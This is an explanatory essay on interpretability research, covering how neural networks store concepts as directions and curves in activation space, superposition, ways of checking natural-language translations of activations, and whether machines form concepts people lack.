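# Making Machine Concepts Readable: High-Dimensional Representations, Interfaces and the Limits of Human Understanding

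## What a machine representation is, and three reasons people cannot read one

A machine representation is the form in which an artificial neural network holds information while it works. A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units arranged in stages, with settings that come from training on examples rather than from a programmer's instructions. It converts an input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a chess position, into lists of numbers and computes its output from them. Engineers can print out every number, but they usually cannot tell from the numbers what information about the input they represent. Researchers in a field called interpretability try to work this out. Most look for familiar human concepts in the numbers. Some also look for concepts with no human counterpart, and for signs, pictures or training for people that would make those concepts understandable.

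### From a sentence to a list of numbers

A language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Given the line of verse "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it first splits the line into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Each token gets a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model. The lists then pass through a series of stages called layers, and each layer uses them to calculate something that it adds to them. The list at one token and one layer is called an activation. With ten tokens, fifty layers and five thousand numbers per activation (round figures, not those of any particular model), this one line produces two and a half million numbers.

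Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 the line as the opening of a rhyming couplet. They found evidence that at the line break, before the model writes the second line, its activation contains a plan to end that line on "rabbit", although none of the activation's numbers is labeled "rabbit".

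An invented network with only three numbers per activation shows how a concept can sit in such a list. Suppose that at some layer four words produce these activations:

| Word | Activation | Score along the direction (0.6, −0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| rabbit | (2, −1, 1) | 2.0 |
| mouse | (1, −2, 3) | 2.2 |
| carrot | (−1, 2, 1) | −2.2 |
| cheese | (−2, 1, 3) | −2.0 |

Three numbers fix a point in ordinary space, so each word has a position. The latent space is the space of all activations the network can hold at that layer. A direction is an arrow in that space, and is also a list of three numbers. We find how far a word lies along the arrow by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. For "rabbit", this gives 0.6 × 2 + (−0.8) × (−1) + 0 × 1 = 2.0. Both animals score about 2 and both foods about −2. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and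 "animal" is one of this network's features if its later layers use that difference.

None of the three numbers encodes "animal" by itself, because the feature is spread across two of them. In a real network, a feature can be spread across thousands of numbers and share them with other features. This sharing happens through superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Researchers can also change what the network represents by adding a multiple of a direction, which they call steering. For example, adding 4.2 times the arrow to "carrot" gives (1.52, −1.36, 1), which is very near "rabbit".

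*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) describes a common way to find such an arrow in a real network. Researchers collect inputs that show the concept and inputs that do not, record the network's activations for both groups, and fit a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The arrow perpendicular to the boundary is the concept's direction. This method assumes that concepts lie along straight lines. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption strong but finds surprisingly wide support for it. Some language models, however, arrange weekdays and months in circles.

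Not every way of dividing up a latent space should count as a feature. The rule "first number above 0.37" divides the invented space, but nothing suggests that the network uses that division. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) calls any set of possible activations a property, and reserves the term "representation" for a property that tracks some regularity across many contexts and takes part in the network's computation in a reproducible way.

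### Too many numbers, no word, no percept

A person may be unable to understand an activation for any of three reasons, and the solution depends on which one applies.

The simplest reason is volume. Even if every feature were as familiar as "animal", the reader would still face thousands of numbers at once. Grouping the numbers into concepts helps only up to a point. A formal description can be extended indefinitely ("small and round and red and..."), but, as *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) notes, people's limited capacity for computation restricts which descriptions they can use. The remedy is to select and compress, by showing the few features that matter, drawing a picture or writing a summary. However, leaving things out can remove essential information. Yeh and colleagues give the extreme case of a model whose output depends on whether an odd number of switches are on, so someone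 who knows the position of every switch but one can only guess the output.

A second difficulty is that there may be no word for what a number represents. In the invented network, the last number is 1 for "rabbit" and "carrot" and 3 for "mouse" and "cheese". It could represent "found in a kitchen" or "belongs in a story about a mouse", but four examples are too few to tell, and English may have no term for the right answer. People may still be able to understand a concept they have no word for. English speakers can see both lighter and darker blue, even though English has one basic word for them where Russian has two. Pierucci and colleagues describe having a word and having a representation as separate properties.

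When people have no word for a machine's concept, they can use a long description instead. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) accepts this but compares it to having to describe a house every time one wants to mention one. The remedy is a new word, or a set of examples from which a person can learn the concept without one. Using an old word is a tempting mistake, because people can then overlook the parts of the concept that the word doesn't cover.

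A gap in the vocabulary can sometimes be detected indirectly. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a missing concept makes the concepts people already have relate to one another in ways that cannot all be consistent, and reports detecting such contradictions in real language and vision tasks.

The hardest concepts to read are those that rest on differences people do not perceive. An electronic nose records the combined response of several gas sensors to a chemical over time, and some artificial fingertips record touch as detailed images of a surface deforming. Pierucci and colleagues argue that networks trained on such signals may learn stable and useful distinctions for which people have no perceptual category. Naming these distinctions would help little, because someone who cannot tell two odours apart cannot know which name applies to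 which. The difference first has to be converted into something people can perceive, perhaps a colour or a sound, and they then have to practise recognising it.

It is less clear whether language models present this last difficulty, because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. The nearest equivalent would be a pattern spread so thinly over a document that no reader notices it. Pierucci and colleagues give a hypothetical example that links a form of argument, a habit of pronoun use and scattered rare tokens.

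### Two overlapping circles

Much of the discussion of machine-only concepts, meaning distinctions that a network uses and people do not yet have, goes back to a diagram by Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports that she used it in a talk at a machine-learning conference. Circle H holds what people have representations for, and circle M, which partly overlaps it, holds what machines have representations for. In the version that Schut and colleagues published, each circle covers concepts, knowledge and the abilities that come with them. The overlap is what both know, H − M is what only people know, and M − H is what only machines know. The usual example of something in M − H is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol.

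The best evidence that the overlap is real comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can still be predicted accurately from the program's activations. The match may be looser than the drawing suggests. Hewitt and colleagues expect that close inspection of a seemingly shared concept, such as whether a text's sentiment is positive or negative, would reveal differences between the human and machine versions, but this is a premise of their argument, not a finding.

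Pierucci and colleagues redraw the diagram with H wholly inside M. Their H contains only those of a model's representations that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, so it excludes human knowledge that the model lacks. For Schut and colleagues, the machine-only region contains things that people might learn, and teaching would enlarge H. Pierucci and colleagues go further, allowing that no human concept may express what a representation distinguishes, even when investigators can locate, measure and manipulate it. They therefore treat finding a representation and interpreting it as separate tasks.

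Neither drawing shows how much information a representation contains. An activation composed entirely of shared concepts would fall in the overlap and still be too long for a person to read. H also varies between people, since a grandmaster's circle includes chess concepts that a beginner's does not. So whether a representation is unreadable always depends on the reader's training and how much time they have.

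### Languages, interfaces and how to check them

In the abstract of her ICLR talk, *Beyond interpretability*, Kim says she is aiming for a language through which people could learn from AI, imperfect like every language but useful. A representation language is a system of signs with rules for combining them, so that a finite number of signs can express an unlimited number of meanings. A list of feature labels has signs but almost no rules for combining them. A representation language need not resemble speech. According to The Daily Princetonian (2025), Kim gave the example of mathematical notation, which is entirely invented but which children still learn. She also expects different tasks to need different languages.

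An interface is what a person sees and can change. A printed chart of active features gives the person something to see, and adding a slider for each feature also lets them act on the network. In the couplet experiment, the representation language was English. A second model translated the activation at the line break into a few short paragraphs, which the researchers could rewrite and convert back into numbers.

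Any translation of this kind can sound convincing but still be wrong. There are three ways to check one, and each misses errors that another can catch.

**Rebuilding.** Can a network recover the original activation from the translation alone? The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

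A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means no improvement on guessing the mean. In the invented network, the mean is (0, 0, 2), and each of the four words lies at a squared distance of 6 from it. Suppose the translation is one word, "animal" or "food", and the rebuilding network outputs the midpoint of the two animals or of the two foods. The squared error falls to 1.5, so the FVE is 1 − 1.5/6 = 0.75. This score is high even though the translation loses the distinction held in the last number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' English translations of Claude activations score 0.6 to 0.8.

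If the translator instead wrote "duke" for every animal and "bishop" for every food, a rebuilding network trained on those words would again score exactly 0.75. Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise this objection to real systems in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that successful rebuilding shows that a text carries enough information to identify an activation, but the text may still describe it falsely. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which the true explanation of an activation outscored explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. The paper conjectures that the same scoring cannot separate a true explanation from a fluent alternative in which one claim has been made false.

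A translator can also score well by copying the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a translator that received the activations of twelve consecutive tokens and tended to quote the text word for word. Together with its rebuilding network, it reached an FVE of about 0.8. A network that saw only the last twelve tokens of the text, without an explanation, reached 0.64. The paper's other evaluations suggest that copying is not currently a major problem, but a high score should be compared with a baseline.

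One way to test a translation is to edit it, carry the change back into the network, and check whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Šekrst and Geld take as their benchmark an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced an internal feature for Texas with one for California, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the Texas label had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed as predicted.

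Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did something similar with the couplet. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the English explanation, along with related words. They then rebuilt one activation from the original explanation and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The steering worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Even a success may be weaker evidence than it appears. As Šekrst and Geld suggest about another experiment of this design, the added difference carries the content of the edit, so the model may be responding to it much as it would to a new instruction. If so, a success shows that the activation influences the output but leaves open what the activation represented before the edit.

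A translation is useful if it lets a person do something they could not do before reading it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes having people predict how a machine's concept applies to new examples. For instance, if a model's notion of a good answer favours flowery language, a person who has understood that notion should be able to sort unseen answers as the model would.

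Yeh and colleagues recount an experiment that used this test to compare two interfaces. Fifty people had to work out whether an image classifier relied on the object in a picture or on the caption printed below it. When they saw maps of the important pixels, 52% got it right, which is close to chance, but they were almost always right when they saw scores for the two concepts, object and caption.

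People can also benefit from explanations that contain errors. In a cooking game that Kim described in her talk, players received machine advice tied to a goal, such as chopping tomatoes for the pasta sauce. Advice given during training helped players as much when it contained some errors as when it was perfect. An improvement in people's skill is therefore weak evidence that the explanation they received was accurate.

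## How networks store concepts in their activations

An activation is a list of numbers, each the output of one neuron, which is one of a network's arithmetic units. If every neuron responded to a single concept, someone could label each neuron once and then read an activation by checking which labeled neurons were active. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that some neurons in image classifiers do respond to a single concept, such as curves, but that such neurons seem rare in large language models.

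### One neuron, several meanings

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows a neuron in an image network that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes how a neuron in a language model might respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Searching for the one neuron that represents a concept usually fails, because a concept tends to shift the activations of many neurons a little instead of switching one on.

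Word intrusion tests give a rough measure of whether a single number in a word's list has a clear meaning to people. A person sees several words that score highly on that number, plus one that does not, and has to spot the odd one out. This is easy if the number has a clear meaning. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which people's accuracy was 57% on the original lists and 71% after researchers had rewritten each list so that most of its entries were zero. In another experiment, a similar rewriting raised accuracy from 46% to 92%.

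Someone who labels the image neuron "car" after seeing its response to a few photographs will then report cars in pictures of animals. If they switch the neuron off to make the network ignore cars, they may also damage its recognition of animals.

### Many coordinate systems, one computation

Some lists have no neurons to label. One example is the residual stream, the running list that the layers add to at each token in a transformer, the design behind most language models. Elhage and colleagues explain that its individual numbers are largely a matter of convention, because you can apply any reversible linear transformation to the list, and the inverse to the weights that read from it, without changing what the model computes.

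In the invented network with three numbers per activation, we can rotate the space by replacing the first two numbers, *a* and *b*, with 0.6*a* − 0.8*b* and 0.8*a* + 0.6*b*. "Rabbit" changes from (2, −1, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and "carrot" from (−1, 2, 1) to (−2.2, 0.4, 1). The first number is now the "animal" score, which previously had to be computed from two numbers. If we rotate the next layer's weights to match, the network's output stays the same for every input. We therefore can't tell from the computation whether "animal" occupies one number or two.

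Stretching the space has a stranger effect. Multiply the third number by ten and divide the weights that read it by ten, and the output again stays the same. But "rabbit" and "carrot", which used to point 120 degrees apart, are now only 24 degrees apart. Researchers often use the angle between two vectors to judge how similar two concepts are, and here the angle depends on a choice of units. (A real transformer also rescales its activations between layers, which rules out some stretches but leaves rotations largely free.)

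*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same freedom at a language model's output, where a matched pair of transformations leaves every next-token probability unchanged. It uses a proposed remedy, the causal inner product, which measures angles in a way that puts the model's context and token vectors in one space. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, this inner product also gives a single geometry for detecting a concept and steering the model with it.

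Coordinates matter where a network applies the same nonlinear step to each number separately, for instance by setting negative values to zero, because rotating the list before that step would change the result. Elhage and colleagues call these coordinates a privileged basis and use the word "neuron" only for its axes. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with individual numbers but does not guarantee that they will.

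A single number in a residual stream, such as the 1,207th, may therefore have no meaning beyond an arbitrary choice of coordinates. A small angle between two concepts may also reflect that choice rather than a relationship between the concepts.

### Concepts as directions

Directions are a better candidate than single numbers, because a direction can be re-expressed in any coordinate system. The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. Elhage and colleagues divide it into two claims. First, an activation breaks down into features that make sense independently of one another. Second, each feature has a direction, and the activation is the sum of these directions, weighted by how strongly each feature is present:

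activation ≈ x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here w₁ is the direction of the first feature and x₁ is its strength. The features can be complicated functions of the input, but the step from features to activation has to be linear.

We have good reason to expect networks to store features as directions. They compute mostly by multiplying and adding, so a later neuron can pick out a feature stored this way in a single step. The best-known evidence is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Researchers have since found directions for whether a statement is true, for the latitude and longitude of places and for people's birth years.

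Klindt and colleagues directly tested whether the activations for separate concepts add together. They generated an image of an elephant, one of a pink ball, and one containing both, and gave all three to an image network. The sum of the activations for the two separate images closely matched the activation for the combined image. Across ten such examples, the match was well above the baseline, while adding the images' pixels showed no such effect. The result also held for photographs of a dog and a cat.

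The linear representation hypothesis is hard to test. Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, so a defender can often rescue the claim by redefining them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is really a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. Someone who regards two networks as equivalent after any rotation is making a different claim from someone who also allows stretching. A theorem described in *Beyond the Black Box* limits this ambiguity by showing that, under certain conditions, a linear property holds either in all models that give the same output probabilities or in none of them, so it cannot be a quirk of one training run.

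The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) concludes that many high-level concepts behave approximately as directions, but not all do. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, though treating an approximate direction as exact can cause serious mistakes. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, trained classifiers on artificial images of coloured and patterned shapes. As the association between red and triangles in the images grew stronger, the directions found for "red" and "triangle" became entangled, and "red" scored as more important to the class of striped triangles. An investigator who assumed that the direction for "red" represented only colour could conclude that the classifier relied on colour, when the direction had partly picked up shape.

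### Three features in two dimensions

Two features never interfere if their directions are at right angles. A space can hold only as many such directions as it has dimensions, so a plane holds two and a 4,096-dimensional space holds 4,096. Superposition lets a network represent more features than this by allowing their directions to overlap.

Take three features and give them arrows of length 1 in a plane, spaced 120 degrees apart:

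w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two features' arrows is −0.5. The network stores a set of features by adding up the arrows of those present. To read a feature back, it takes the dot product of the sum with that feature's arrow and replaces any negative result with zero.

| Features present | Stored activation | Readings | After cutting negatives to zero |
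|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| All three | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is present, it is recovered perfectly. When two are present, the correct two are still identifiable, but each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel out, leaving the same activation as when none are present.

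Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three features independently appears in one input out of twenty, 95% of the inputs with any of them have exactly one, and the network recovers it without error. If each appears in half of all inputs, the figure drops to 43%, and the network may do better to keep two features at right angles and drop the third. Superposition therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning usually absent.

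Someone reading this network without knowing about the overlap could mistake two strong features for two weak ones. They could also take the raw reading of −0.5 to mean the input contains the opposite of a feature, or (0, 0) to mean it contains nothing.

### Why large spaces have more room

Three arrows in a plane cannot all be perpendicular to one another, but in 4,096 dimensions, two arrows of length 1 chosen at random are almost always close to perpendicular. Their dot product is the sum of 4,096 small products. Each entry of an arrow has a typical size of 1/64, so each product has a typical size of 1/4,096, and it is as likely to be negative as positive. Because the signs are random, most of the sum cancels, and its typical size grows only with the square root of the number of terms. The square root of 4,096 is 64, so the dot product has a typical size of 64 × 1/4,096 = 1/64, or about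 0.016, which corresponds to an angle within about one degree of a right angle.

One active feature thus disturbs the reading of any other by only about 1.6% of its own strength. Disturbances from different features partly cancel, so with 100 features active at full strength, the typical error is 10/64, or about 0.16, which a network can remove by ignoring small readings. With 1,000 active, the error is about 0.49, and false readings start to become hard to distinguish from real ones. Interference therefore limits how many features can be active at once far more than how many the network can store. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) expresses this as an ordering, with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than possible combinations of them.

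Crowding still has a price. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, use a classical lower bound. If *v* arrows of length 1 share *m* dimensions, the size of the largest overlap is at least

√((v − m) ÷ (m(v − 1)))

For three arrows in a plane, the bound is exactly 0.5, so no arrangement has a smaller maximum overlap than the triangle. When there are many more arrows than dimensions, the bound approaches 1/√m, the typical overlap of random arrows in m dimensions. At most m(m + 1)/2 arrows can be arranged so that every pair overlaps by the same minimal amount, which is 3 arrows in a plane and about 8.4 million in 4,096 dimensions. If some larger overlaps are acceptable, there can be many more arrows.

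Assuming one concept per dimension would therefore seriously underestimate how many concepts a network can represent. An auditor who identified 4,096 features in a 4,096-dimensional space and declared the list complete could have missed most of what the network represents.

### From toy models to real text

Superposition is geometrically possible, and in 2022 Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce it without anyone designing it. They trained small networks to compress a list of made-up features into a shorter list and then rebuild the original. Each feature was zero with a set probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, and errors on some features counted more than errors on others. As in the triangle example, the rebuilding step used the same directions as the storing step and set negative results to zero, after adding a constant learned in training.

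With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. In a larger test with twenty features and five dimensions, a version that set negative readings to zero stored more features as sparsity rose, while a version without that step kept only the five most important, however sparse the features were. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the features formed groups with shapes such as opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

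Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly a quirk of their setup and said it was very unclear what would generalise to real networks. Liu and colleagues later examined the vectors that four families of open language models use to score each possible next token. The models had about 100 million to 70 billion parameters (the settings that training adjusts). A model can have more than fifty thousand of these vectors in a space of a few thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between the vectors fell roughly as 1/m, as the theory predicts. This supports superposition for tokens, though random vectors would show the same trend, and the test did not examine more abstract features.

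Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, addressed a bigger limitation of the original work. Its main toy experiments used features that occurred independently, but in real text "December" and "Christmas" tend to appear together. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of about 1.6 million chunks of Wikipedia text, and trained a similar network to compress and rebuild these records. Overlap between the representations of related words was useful, because the presence of "December" helped the network rebuild "Christmas". When the network compressed each record to only 200 numbers, words formed clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 numbers and returned when training penalised large weights.

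The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. A standard statistical analysis of the month words in the text, without a neural network, produced the same circle, so the shape can come just from which words people use together.

Treating all overlap between concepts' representations as noise discards real information about related concepts. But because of this overlap, a raised "Christmas" score may mean only that the text mentions December.

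### Concepts that need more than one direction

The circle of months is also a problem for the idea that every concept has a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need several dimensions. They excluded any that split into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as dog breeds might. They searched with sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few vectors in a large learned dictionary. They found circles for days and months in both Mistral 7B and GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In GPT-2 they also found one for the years of the twentieth century.

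A circle suits the days of the week because Sunday is next to Monday, and adding two days means turning by two-sevenths of a circle. No single direction can represent this arrangement. If Monday is at the top of a circle of radius 1, measuring only height gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value, 0.62.

To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 day questions and 143 of 144 month questions, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125, respectively. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 8 day questions right, about as many as guessing would. In the two larger models, the researchers then moved the activation's position on the circle to that of a different day or month and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost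 as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a question about the other day or month.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found little evidence that the gaps between the days on the circle have a meaning of their own, such as hours. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation slightly towards Sunday, which seemed to suggest that they do. In the later paper's more thorough tests, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, compared with gaps of 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by about a minute, while an equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one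 to two hours.

Even when a sentence was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", most activations moved inwards along the line for one of the two days instead of settling between them. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. A researcher who read a point between Monday and Tuesday as "late on Monday" or "either day" would therefore be giving meaning to a region that the model hardly uses. Gupta and colleagues warn that this might not apply to continuous concepts, such as colour. They also cite a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues, which reports that Llama answers questions about cyclic concepts by ordinary base-10 addition, so it is unclear how much of the arithmetic the circle explains.

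Some curves do carry meaning along their whole length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of fixed width. The model receives only tokens, not the page layout, so it must compute how many characters the current line already contains. If 42 characters of a 50-character line are in use, "tin" still fits but "aluminum" does not.

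When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages traced a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear formula can still predict the count from the activation with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, so a close linear fit doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction.

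One dimension is too few because 150 counts placed along it would either sit so close together that noise blurs them or require very large values. Giving each count its own dimension would use more dimensions than necessary. A curve in a few dimensions keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable and makes it easy to compare the current count with the line width. An attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, rotates the curve for the current count to line up with the curve for the line width. It leaves a slight offset, so the head responds strongly when the line is nearly full.

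Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses this curve. Removing its six dimensions strongly affected predictions only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the stored count with another changed whether the model broke the line. Although the linear fit has an R² of 0.985, trying to change the count by pushing the activation along the fitted direction would move it off the curve, to a point that ordinary text may never produce.

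Engels and colleagues revise the linear hypothesis to fit these findings. They propose that an activation is still a sum of many sparse features, but that some features occupy a small space of several dimensions instead of a line. They found few clear examples other than calendar features and could not tell whether multidimensional features are rare or their method missed them.

### One concept across many tokens and layers

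Even the right direction or curve is useful only at the right token and layer. In the calendar questions, the day is first stored in the activation at its own token, such as "Monday". Engels and colleagues found that the models copy it to the final token at around layers 15 to 17. After that, changing the day at its original token has much less effect on the answer. A researcher who changed that token's activation only in a late layer might wrongly conclude that the model ignores the day.

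Several components can also build a concept together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's first layer, each attention head that helps count characters produces outputs that lie close to a straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs of these heads are added together. Studying any one head alone would suggest that the model counts badly, but the five most important heads in that layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

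A direction that works in one layer may also fail in the next. Schut carried a direction for "striped" forward from one layer of an image classifier to a later one and found that it did not match the direction trained there. Training on images with stripes on the left also gave a different direction from training on images with stripes on the right. Two researchers who test the same classifier using different layers or example images could therefore disagree about whether stripes matter to its decisions.

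## Whether machines form concepts that people lack

People know what a stripe is, even if they disagree about whether stripes matter to a classifier. It is harder to tell whether networks also rely on distinctions that no person has, which would fall in the machine-only region of Kim's diagram. One view is that they do, because training rewards whatever predicts the right output, whether or not people can see it. The opposing view is that capable networks form much the same concepts as one another, and perhaps as people, because they all learn about the same world.

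### Labels that look wrong

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network misclassify it. A pattern too faint for people to notice, added to a photograph of a dog, can change a classifier's answer to "cat". *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that such patterns often carry real information about cats, though many researchers had regarded the error as a malfunction.

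They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an adversary makes the worst possible small change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. A faint texture slightly more common in photographs of cats would be one, since a small alteration can add or remove it.

To test the idea, the researchers gave each training image a new label, usually a wrong one, and altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it that label. A person would still see a dog marked "cat" and conclude that the data was mislabelled. The researchers then trained new classifiers on only these images and their new labels, and tested them on normal photographs with correct labels.

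| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with labels swapped by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. The last row is the most informative. If every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a classifier that learned what dogs look like to us would get normal photographs of dogs wrong. The classifiers did far better than that, so they must have learned something else that also holds in normal photographs.

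Different networks also seem to learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on altered images made with one network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the altered images.

Later work limits what we can conclude from this. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of familiar ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, people have the concept but miss a faint signal of it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reasons that if non-robust features were as useful as natural ones, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone, and concludes that they are not real features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates the adversarial examples that use non-robust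 features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's settings. Fooling a network therefore doesn't show that it has a concept people lack. The mislabelled images are better evidence, because what the classifiers learned from them was useful elsewhere, but the experiment doesn't show what the features are.

### Noise that a network treats as a photograph

An adversarial example changes a network's response while looking unchanged to a person. Conversely, a model metamer is a stimulus that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image or sound, however different it looks or sounds to people. The name comes from research on human perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart.

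Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers from random noise. They recorded a network's activations for a natural image at one stage, then repeatedly adjusted the pixels of the noise until it produced matching activations. They kept a metamer only if its activations matched the natural image's far more closely than those of random image pairs match each other, and if the network put the metamer and the natural image in the same class.

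People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Across ten vision networks, including five trained on larger datasets, people did worse on metamers matched at later stages and came close to guessing at the latest ones. Results were similar for two speech networks, where listeners had to pick the right word out of 793. Late-stage metamers mostly looked or sounded like noise. Metamers from networks trained without labels were no easier to recognise overall. Training on adversarial examples made the metamers easier to recognise, but late-stage ones were still harder than natural images.

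These results are striking, but they are weak evidence for machine-only concepts. A metamer exposes a difference that people notice and the network discards, so it mainly shows that the network's boundary for "dog" differs from ours. Other networks usually failed to recognise the metamers too, and they did better on the metamers that people found easier. Much of the mismatch is therefore specific to a single network rather than a general difference between machines and people. People may have their own blind spots, but nobody can run the same procedure on a brain to find them.

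If the mismatch is specific to each network, matching several networks at once should reduce it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that it does, but the improvement depends on the networks' design. Groups of transformers trained to resist adversarial examples produced metamers that looked natural yet scored low on recognisability.

### Why networks might converge

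*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for convergence. It argues that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. It gives three reasons: larger networks can fit more of the data, fewer representations work for a network that must do many tasks, and training favours simple solutions.

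Huh and colleagues use mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which compares the items that two networks place close together rather than their individual activations. For each picture in a captioned set, they find the ten others that a vision network places closest to it, and the ten captions that a language network places closest to its caption. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear in both lists. Among 78 vision networks, those that performed better on a range of tasks were also more alike. Language networks that predicted text better were more similar to vision networks, but the score reached only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. They leave open whether that counts as strong similarity.

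They also give a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Certain networks learn to judge whether two observations occurred close together, and in the ideal case the similarity they assign to a pair *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

log [P(a and b together) ÷ (P(a) × P(b))]

If two colours each appear in 1% of scenes, they would appear together by chance in 0.01%. If they actually appear together in 0.08%, the ratio is 8 and the similarity is about 2.1. If pictures and text each record every event completely, with one picture and one description per event, the ratios are the same in both, and networks trained on either should learn the same similarities.

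Research on colour offers some support for convergence. Huh and colleagues derived one arrangement of colours from how they occur together in images and others from language networks, and all roughly resembled the arrangement in human colour perception. This evidence is more relevant to our question than most because it includes people. But real pictures and text do not record the same things, and Huh and colleagues themselves ask how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also concede that systems built for one narrow task may not converge, and that researchers' preference for human-like systems could account for some of the convergence.

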